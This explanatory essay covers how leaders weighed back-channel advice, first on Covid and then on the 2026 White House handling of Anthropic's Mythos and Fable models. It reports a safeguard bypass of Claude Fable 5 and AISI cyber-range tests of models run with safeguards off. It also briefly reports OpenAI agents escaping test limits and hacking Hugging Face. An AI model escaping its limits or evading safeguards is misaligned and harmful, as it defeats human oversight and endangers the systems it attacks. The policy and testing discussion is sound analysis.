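By then Johnson had heard the argument. On Saturday 14 March, Cummings wheeled a whiteboard showing three possible epidemics into the prime minister's office. With no restrictions, more than 100,000 people would die in hospital corridors. Under the official plan fewer would die, but the epidemic would still overwhelm the NHS. In the third, a lockdown would keep cases within the hospitals' capacity. Ben Warner explained the data and Cummings explained its implications. Ben Warner remembers broad agreement, including from Johnson, that the government had to suppress the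 virus. Marc Warner, who was there in case Johnson had questions about the data, believes the prime minister wanted to consult Vallance and Whitty before deciding.

There is good evidence that the meeting mattered. The slides for the government's crisis meeting two days earlier had not listed lockdown as an option. Ben Warner knows of no earlier meeting at which anyone asked Johnson to choose between slowing the epidemic and suppressing it. Marc Warner thought Johnson left with a substantially different understanding of the danger.

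But SAGE's own members were reaching the same conclusion. When Ben Warner asked at its 13 March meeting whether the planned measures were enough, Ferguson, John Edmunds and Jeremy Farrar insisted they were not. On 15 March Angela McLean, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, sent SAGE a graph almost identical to Warner's. Whitty told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government already had SAGE's information, and that he and Vallance, like Warner and Cummings, had stressed the urgency. Gowers doubts that he influenced policy directly. Cummings already wanted faster action, and Gowers thinks he mainly reassured him that he had not missed an important counterargument.

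The outsiders probably brought the decision forward by a few days at most, but even that was valuable when cases were doubling about every three days. Ferguson, although an official scientist, had used the same route. On 10 March he emailed Ben Warner a forecast of 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak and warned that the worst outcome would be to accept the plan and then abandon it mid-crisis. He was extremely keen for Johnson to see the material, which suggests he doubted it would reach him through official channels.

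### The Red Dawn emails

A similar group in the United States had no equivalent of Cummings. In January 2020 Duane Caneva, chief medical officer at the Department of Homeland Security, started an email chain called "Red Dawn". Its members included doctors, academics and officials from several agencies. Some of them had worked on pandemic planning under President George W. Bush. The New York Times published many of the emails that April.

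Carter Mecher, a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs, wrote on 28 January that the outbreak was going to be bad. He later studied the Diamond Princess, a quarantined cruise ship where doctors could test nearly everyone aboard and count infections that hospitals on land would miss. He used this and other early outbreaks to argue for closing schools and limiting gatherings before hospitals filled. The group also discussed evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. James Lawler, another member, told hospital executives in late February that his best guess was 480,000 American deaths, a number the country passed a year later despite the restrictions.

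Robert Kadlec, the health department's head of emergency preparedness, was on the chain. According to the Times, he and other officials planned to recommend social distancing to President Donald Trump in the last week of February. Then Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warned the public that the virus would disrupt daily life. The stock market fell, Trump was furious, and the officials never held their meeting with him. The group had plenty of expertise, but nobody in it could insist on seeing the president. Trump announced distancing guidelines on 16 March, nearly three weeks after Messonnier's warning.

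### A malaria drug and a television doctor

Hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, got to Trump much faster. In March 2020 a French team led by Didier Raoult reported that it cleared the virus from patients. After six days, 14 of 20 treated patients tested negative, compared with 2 of 16 who did not get the drug. The researchers had not assigned patients to groups at random, and they had left out six who began treatment, including one who died and three who went into intensive care. If those six count as failures, the success rate falls from 70% to 54%. The researchers measured virus on swabs, so the study could not show whether the drug saved lives.

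Commentators on Fox News promoted the drug within days, and on 19 March Trump praised it at a White House briefing. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease specialist, said the next day that the evidence was anecdotal. But people Trump knew kept promoting the drug to him. The Washington Post reported that his lawyer, Rudy Giuliani, discussed it with him by phone, and that the Fox presenter Laura Ingraham brought two doctors to the White House to recommend it. On 28 March the Food and Drug Administration authorised it for some hospital patients.

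Large trials then found no clear benefit from hydroxychloroquine. Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to the drug and 3,155 to ordinary care. Within 28 days, 27% of those who took the drug had died, against 25% of the others. The difference could have been chance, but the trial practically ruled out a large benefit, because the uncertainty range included at most a 3% relative reduction in deaths. An American trial of 821 people exposed to the virus found no clear evidence that the drug prevented infection. The agency withdrew its authorisation in June.

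Trump found another adviser, Scott Atlas, through television. Atlas, a radiologist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, had argued on Fox News for reopening schools and concentrating protection on older people. He joined the White House in August 2020. He had no background in infectious disease, and many of his Stanford colleagues publicly disputed his claims about the virus. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, later said that Trump had presented graphs she had not made and that Atlas had brought in a parallel stream of data.

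Atlas denied that he wanted to let the virus spread, and his concern about the harm of closing schools has held up better than his other advice. But Trump, who wanted to reopen the economy, had hired someone who already agreed with him. Trump turned a private view into official advice when he gave Atlas a White House post, without first asking infectious disease specialists to test it.

### Johnson invites the dissenters

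Johnson handled outside dissent more carefully that autumn. On 20 September he held an online meeting on whether the government should intervene again. The *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (2023) lists the participants. Carl Heneghan and Sunetra Gupta, both of Oxford, opposed tighter restrictions, and Anders Tegnell described Sweden's approach. Edmunds and McLean made the more conventional case. All five submitted papers, and Vallance and Whitty attended to respond.

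Edmunds advised a large and immediate response, and his figures showed that waiting would lead to far more cases. Johnson wrote that he was willing to be persuaded by the sceptics, but that under questioning they seemed to agree with SAGE. He said the meeting increased his confidence in the official advice. But Gupta emailed the next day to say that she had not been able to reply to Edmunds and McLean. Officials circulated answers to her points, but Johnson doesn't think he saw them.

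SAGE met that same day and included a short lockdown in its list of options. The Week's *Revealed* reported after the papers came out that SAGE had warned of "a very large epidemic with catastrophic consequences" without urgent action. Johnson rejected the lockdown. He had long placed Edmunds at "the gloomier end of the spectrum" and wanted to give a new limit of six people per gathering time to work. His decision seems at odds with his claim that the meeting had strengthened his trust in the scientists. The sceptics may have influenced him more than he admits, or he may have given more weight to the economy.

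### What made a back-channel useful

| Case | New evidence | Official experts' chance to answer | Record | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings' network | Some hospital data and a new comparison of official figures | Apparently the next day | Whiteboard photograph, some emails | Marc Warner's firm had an NHS contract |
| Red Dawn | New analysis of early outbreaks | Yes, several were on the chain | Emails | No obvious one |
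| Hydroxychloroquine | One small, flawed study | Only after Trump had praised it | Little beyond press reports | Mostly belief in the drug |
| Atlas | A rival reading of the data | Limited | Mostly public statements and later testimony | Commitment to a position |
| September 2020 meeting | Papers from both sides | Yes, in the meeting | Papers and a list of participants | Commitment to a position |

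New evidence is useful only if someone else can check it. Ben Warner's comparison needed little more than subtraction, so Vallance could have found a mistake in it within hours. Testing whether hydroxychloroquine worked required a trial lasting months. Trump could reasonably have asked for that trial right away, but he had no good reason to promote the drug before the results were in.

The clearest difference between the good cases and the bad ones seems to be whether the official experts had a chance to answer the outsider. Hearing from them protects the leader when the outsider has missed something obvious, as Marc Warner feared he had in March 2020. But officials may defend the mistake the outsider is trying to correct, so the leader needs to hear their reply in person, preferably with the outsider in the room.

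Advice is easier to correct later if there is a record of it, and the record from Downing Street is poor. Marc Warner received no agenda or minutes for his two meetings with Johnson and took no notes. Downing Street could not recover Ben Warner's emails with Ferguson, and one survives only because he had kept a printout. Cummings told the inquiry that the official strategy was already seen as a "joke" when the government published it in early March. According to the BBC, when he was asked for emails in which he had said so, he did not know whether any existed. The doubling time that Marc Warner remembers may well be accurate, but he was recalling it about three years later, when the speed of the virus's spread was well known.

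In the pandemic cases, an adviser's financial stake was a weak warning of bad advice. Faculty had won its NHS contract in open competition, and its chief executive was largely right about the epidemic. Giuliani and Ingraham had no obvious financial interest in the old, cheap drug they recommended. Asking these advisers what result would change their minds would have been more useful than asking about their finances. Financial interests deserve more attention when an executive calls about another company's product, as Amazon's chief executive did about Anthropic's models in June 2026.

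### The advice that nobody remembers

These cases are a poor guide to how often back-channels are right, because people remember the ones that mattered. Suppose 100 people privately tell a leader that the official advice is wrong, and 10 of them are correct. Historians might write about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 who were wrong, since most bad advice has no effect. A reader would find 17 cases, nearly half of them correct, although the true rate was 10%.

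People can also exaggerate in hindsight what a back-channel achieved. During the Cuban missile crisis, the television reporter John Scali discussed possible terms with Aleksandr Feklisov, a KGB officer in Washington. Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents* (1995) explains that until 1989 people generally assumed the Kremlin had used Feklisov to reach the White House. Soviet evidence later indicated that he had acted without the Kremlin's authority.

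The evidence from Downing Street in 2020 has the same problem. Marc Warner belonged to three overlapping clusters of WhatsApp groups with ministers, officials, scientists and friends. He routinely deleted his messages under his clients' data policies, so nobody can use them to count the bad ideas that circulated alongside the good ones.

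## How the White House took advice on AI models in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of American companies Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time. It could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks on its own, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public. By July, President Donald Trump had dropped one executive order on AI testing and signed a weaker one. His administration had also forced two newer models offline and then let them return.

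Most accounts of these decisions come from anonymous officials and people close to the companies, many of whom had reason to defend one side. The accounts largely agree on what happened and when, but differ on why.

### Wiles and Bessent become the route to Trump

Officials reacted to Mythos Preview with days of urgent, round-the-clock calls. One official called it a "red flashing light", according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarised Wall Street Journal reporting. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent feared that hackers could use such a model to destabilise the banking system.

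The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The officials who needed to understand Mythos therefore had poor relations with the people who knew it best.

On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said Wiles was supposed to hear Amodei out, decide which of his claims were nonsense and plan a way forward. Wiles, a political strategist, therefore faced Goldman's problem of judging an expert without being one, and this expert was describing his own product. Another official suspected that Anthropic was using Mythos to "find friendly ears in the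 government". The suspicion was reasonable, because a company that warns how powerful its product is also advertises it. But Anthropic had shared the model with the government, so officials did not have to take Amodei's word for what it could do.

Wiles had not usually dealt with AI policy, and Bessent did not oversee AI testing. But banks and other companies trusted Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, and Wiles took his worries about the financial system seriously. She later coordinated the many departments that worked on AI, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler".

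Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had the formal responsibility. Congress had created his office in 2021 to oversee the government's response to new cyber threats, but Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, doubted that it was leading the response to Mythos. By June he and Bessent were openly at odds inside the administration. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Companies noticed who had influence, and Amazon took a warning to Bessent that month.

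### Sacks's call and a weaker order

In May officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order that would let AI companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the testing at CAISSI, its AI testing centre (then called CAISI), while the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI supported voluntary testing. On 21 May Trump postponed the signing indefinitely, when technology executives were already travelling to Washington for it.

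*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a last-minute telephone campaign led by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until late March and still had influence with him. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all called Trump that Thursday. Sacks reportedly argued that companies would treat the voluntary tests as a licence they had to obtain, and that a future president could easily make the tests compulsory. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

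Earlier that week, Sacks had attended official briefings on the order and reportedly indicated there that he would not oppose it. His change of position surprised and angered Wiles and Bessent, according to Raw Story. As with the worst of the pandemic back-channels, the officials who knew the proposal best had no chance to answer the objection before the president acted on it. Trump could have delayed the signing by a day to hear their reply.

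Sacks was predicting how officials would use a voluntary system rather than giving technical advice, and his concern was fair. Three weeks later the administration forced Anthropic's models offline, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes someone familiar with the decision as calling the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Dropping the order had not prevented licensing, which officials now had to improvise.

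Commercial interest alone does not easily explain the campaign either. The agencies might have tested models from Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies, but they might also have tested those of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders were in favour.

Wiles and Bessent then persuaded Trump to sign a reduced version of the order in June. It shortened the period for government access from 90 days before release to 30, and kept the system voluntary. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for AI cyber threats. The order also gave Wiles a named role in deciding which models it covered. It left only consulting roles for Cairncross's office and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, which had much of the government's cyber expertise.

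The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the administration had already cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The June order did not specify how CISA or the National Security Agency (NSA) would find the people to test advanced models.

### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was a version of the company's new Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 itself was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company.

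Relations between officials and Anthropic were already deteriorating. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Duncan (2026) writes in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that officials then considered export controls but held off after Anthropic withdrew the company's access. According to a Washington Post report cited by Nolan, the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable came out. So when Amazon's warning arrived that week, part of the government already wanted to act.

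Researchers at Amazon who were testing Fable found a way to bypass its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | On a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the finding to White House officials. They encourage him to tell Bessent, and he does so that day | People familiar with Amazon |
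| Thursday evening and Friday morning | At least five other companies also contact senior officials | People familiar with the events |
| Early Friday 12 June | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A source at Anthropic |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposes export controls | Anthropic |
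| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide | Nolan and Axios |
| Sunday 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington to meet officials | A source familiar with Anthropic |

Lutnick telephoned Amodei before sending the letter. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* said Trump had directed Lutnick to make the call. This is one of the few direct signs of Trump's part in the decision.

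The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic also complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received no specific details.

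Americans could still legally use both models. But under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States, so the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising what the letter meant, and Lutnick told him that the goal was indeed to take the models offline.

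There was a reasonable case for moving this fast. Fable was already in public use, and if the bypass was as dangerous as officials believed, a hacker could have exploited it that weekend. Switching off a model is much easier to reverse than evacuating a city. But Anthropic's engineers met officials in person only after the shutdown. By contrast, Jimmy Carter had Harold Denton at Three Mile Island within hours of asking for an expert. On Thursday night, Bessent and Lutnick could have asked for a joint call with Amazon's researchers, Anthropic's engineers and the government's specialists.

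### What the two sides dispute

Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. It argued that the technique was simple, that people could get the same results from other models, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the model had given only the kind of help that people need to defend computer systems. Anthropic had given her the report, so her opinion was not entirely independent. But other cybersecurity experts later told the administration in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

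Officials replied that no other model was as capable as Mythos. If they were right, the same weakness would be more dangerous in Fable than in a rival product, and the experts' letter would not settle the question. But the gap may have been small. By May, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos Preview. Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the government acted against only one company.

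The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. On Saturday Sacks wrote on X that the administration had told Anthropic about the bypass, and that Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. People close to Anthropic say the demand came without details or any earlier sign that the government considered Fable a security threat. These accounts may be compatible, because officials could have spent Friday morning discussing the bypass without mentioning national security or export controls. Anthropic also knew about the finding from Amazon, and defended itself by saying the finding was minor. It probably underestimated how alarmed officials were, but 90 minutes was very little time to correct the misunderstanding.

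A third disagreement concerns China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this when discussing the bypass and the controls. The suspicion would help explain why Lutnick's letter covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable, since a weakness in Fable's safeguards was not an obvious reason to cut off organisations that had permission to use Mythos without them. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, who did not identify the group. If officials did have such evidence, withholding it prevented Anthropic from checking its own access records.

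Amazon's motives are less clear. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a strong reason not to damage the company, but it also developed its own AI models. It is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks, but according to Nolan, Jassy brought up the subject himself. Jassy's interests conflicted, so Bessent would not have learned much by asking about them. He would have learned far more by having someone repeat the researchers' test, which any competent team with access to Fable could have tried.

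At least five other companies also called. By Goldman's reasoning, their calls added much to Amazon's only if they had found the weakness in their own tests, and it is unclear whether they had.

### No interagency review

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one. S&P Global (2026) reports that when Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's call, Kessler answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

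Kessler's answer is plausible but incomplete. The government had known about Mythos since April, so its specialists could easily have judged the model's hacking ability well before June. But they had about a day to judge whether Amazon had found a serious hole in Fable's safeguards. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which could mean before or after the letter.

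Lutnick used a legal instrument that made it easy to skip a review. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally examine a company's application for an export licence. Lutnick instead sent an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop chip makers supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought it stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not written the underlying powers for AI services that people use over the internet.

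Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had written to Lutnick on 18 June, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what analysis officials had done beforehand, whether Anthropic's system differed from others, and whether rivals should expect the same treatment. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in export control law. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether Congress should fund more enforcement without first examining the agency's policies. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next AI company come forward, since the June order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau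 had tools to limit the spread of their models.

He may well be right that the law allowed the decision, but consulting other departments also protects a president from acting on one group's mistake. Consultation might not have changed this decision, because the NSA already favoured controls. It could still have forced someone to write down what the danger was and what Anthropic had to do to remove it. Not having this in writing prolonged the dispute that followed.

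### How the models came back

The first round of talks ended by Tuesday 16 June without agreement. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, although many security experts think no developer knows how to build them. Bessent and Lutnick were with Trump at the G7 summit in France that week, while the specialists met in Washington. The participants there included CAISI, the NSA, Cairncross, the White House science office and Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer. One unnamed source thought a single technical problem would not normally involve so many agencies.

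The discussions improved as they became more technical. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had spoken to Lutnick and Cairncross several times over the first weekend and became more involved as the talks went on. According to one source, Brown could go line by line with government specialists through how the models behaved under stress. Anthropic initially wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, and the company made more.

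That judgment is the best evidence that the government had a real technical concern and was not just punishing a company it disliked. But it comes from a US official with a reason to defend the shutdown, and neither side has published the test results. Both sides seem to have been partly right. Anthropic was able to improve the safeguards in less than three weeks, and it did not withdraw its claim that the original weakness was minor.

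On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to work with the government on protocols, standards and future releases. Officials relaxed the controls on Fable on 30 June, and it was available again worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, but the phrase does not identify a specific technical fix.

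The dispute affected other developers too. On the day Mythos 5 returned to its first users, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had been holding daily technical discussions with officials without knowing what those officials were telling Anthropic. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that export controls are poorly suited to frontier models. They are designed for things that cross a border, but a frontier model's files usually stay on American servers while people abroad use it remotely. He also thinks officials need to decide how flawed a model's safeguards can be, since none are perfect. If they had settled that before June, Lutnick could have told Amodei on the phone what Anthropic had to fix.

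### The Hugging Face incident and the summer meetings

In July, an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved hundreds of coordinated AI agents from OpenAI's systems. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The incident deepened officials' fears about models operating outside human control, according to Raw Story's summary of the Journal's reporting.

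In April, officials had mostly been asking what a hacker or a foreign government might do with a model, and people with experience of cyberattacks could help them answer. Now the question was whether a developer could control its own agents. That depends on how the developer trains, runs and monitors them, and the company holds most of the evidence. The White House would depend on OpenAI for that evidence much as Naoto Kan depended on TEPCO.

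Wiles, Bessent and other officials were already meeting almost every day to discuss the risks and possible safeguards. The meetings began after Trump signed the June order, and the incident gave them a more urgent subject. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), the Hindustan Times' reprint of the Journal's article, shows that they were still going on in mid-September. Sometimes with help from the NSA and the CIA, White House teams, including Vice President JD Vance's, studied how attackers might use AI against power grids and water systems. Health officials joined discussions about biological weapons.

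Regular meetings are better than a chance remark during a call about something else, because officials who talk every day learn whom to trust and what other departments know. But there is little sign that the meetings changed Trump's mind. He remained committed to developing AI faster than China, rejected a coordinated slowdown and publicly dismissed calls for tighter regulation. He may have heard the advice and given more weight to competition, which a president is entitled to do.

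The officials below him had not settled who was in charge either. By September the White House had finalised but not published a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department and the White House science office were competing for control of AI policy. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the science office was made up of "thinkers" and lacked Commerce's legal powers. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news".

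### Departures

The arrangement depended on a few people, and many of them left. Alexandra Seymour, a senior policy official in Cairncross's office, was preparing to leave in May, according to Nextgov's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped Trump's AI policy with Sacks, planned to leave by the end of June. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. Nothing suggests that Lind acted improperly, but his move took technical knowledge from the government to a company whose models the government was reviewing.

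On 6 November Trump announced that Wiles would move to a different role (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). Stephen Miller replaced her as chief of staff. Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November. Two sources said he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reported instead that Miller had pushed for his removal on the grounds that he lacked the credentials for the job. Cairncross had come from Republican politics and had no formal cybersecurity experience when Trump nominated him. That was a real weakness, but it had existed since his appointment, and he had gained some experience from the summer's technical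 talks with Anthropic.

He left during a series of technology failures that included a nationwide halt to flights, a worldwide Outlook outage and disruption to the NSA's classified network. Officials said they had no indication of a coordinated cyberattack. A former CISA official told Sabin (2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*) that the outages had exposed how poorly the administration communicated about cybersecurity. Another former official said constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place".

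Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former head of security at Unilever, to succeed Cairncross. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, holds the job until the Senate confirms her (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump announced in October and that includes Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A senior official defended the overlap between Clayton's jobs as practical. Putting one person in charge could make it clear whom the next company with a warning should call, but it also leaves fewer senior officials who can tell the president that Clayton is wrong.

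After these upheavals, The Information reported that the White House was moving to fill a "void" in AI and cyber policy. Wiles had spent about eight months coordinating the departments and agencies working on AI, and any successor would need time to build the same working relationships.

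## Government bodies that test AI and advise leaders

In June 2026, CAISSI and the NSA did most of their known work on Claude Fable 5 after officials had forced the model offline. A government testing body should be able to advise leaders sooner. Its engineers test frontier models themselves, often before release, so a head of government can consult someone who neither built the model nor invested in it. But the developer still owns the model, and testers can examine only what the developer gives them access to.

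### From access to advice

Testing becomes advice in five steps:

1. A developer agrees to give the testing body access to a model.
2. The testers set the model tasks and record what it does.
3. They write up what they found.
4. They send the finding to an official, a minister or the head of government.
5. That person decides what to do about it.

The developer's consent matters most at the first step. President Trump's June order only asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Companies have cooperated so far, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Britain also relies on voluntary commitments. Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September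 to ask whether they were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her letter followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face.

Once a model is on sale, testers could open an account like any other customer, but they would then face the same safeguards, which only the developer can switch off. Testers can design the tasks without the developer's help, but the developer chooses which version of the model they get and may change it afterwards.

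The access agreement determines whether a developer can delay or edit the written finding, and the American terms are largely secret. On 3 August the White House said it had finished a framework for the reviews, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, or how quickly, a worrying result has to reach the president.

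Developers have no formal say in the last two steps. But while the reviews are voluntary, a leader may have little power to act on an alarming finding. In June, Lutnick had to rely on export controls.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a finding that a minister could act on. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack on its own. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In April, AISI used an easier range in which the testers had deliberately left a way in, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. They left no such route in Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped to review the range's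 security.

Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. The model had to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the administrator account that controls the company's research computers. AISI gave the models only this goal, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The two that succeeded did original security research, testing hypotheses about the defences and building their own tools.

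| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A minister would need to know the test conditions before deciding anything. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how they behave in public use. Automated security software protected the network, but no security team was watching for intruders. The testers had turned off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

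The testers had also misconfigured the router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledged that the models had in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a defended network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately. The difference is not very reassuring, since criminals can often get a foothold by tricking an employee.

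With those limits in mind, a minister could reasonably tell hospitals and power companies to plan for intruders who move further and at much lower cost. The NCSC gave similar advice. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the models' progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC also said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

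The same finding would be a poor basis for ordering OpenAI to withdraw the model. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the released model had tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. In June, officials and Anthropic had argued about whether Fable's safeguards worked. Testing a model with its safeguards off cannot settle such an argument, although it does show how much damage a failure could do. Even then, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study from the summer, cautions that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in real ones.

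On 17 November OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber danger, and AISI concluded that its own results supported this rating. By Goldman's reasoning, the agreement deserves some weight because AISI ran its own experiment and did not just review OpenAI's.

### What testers can say after a day

A success is quicker to establish than a failure. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all of *n* attempts is

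$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.3, Mythos Preview's success rate in April, a model would fail a single attempt 70% of the time and three in a row 34% of the time. Testers would have to see nine failures in a row before the chance of such a run dropped to 4%, but a single success is enough to show that the model can do the task.

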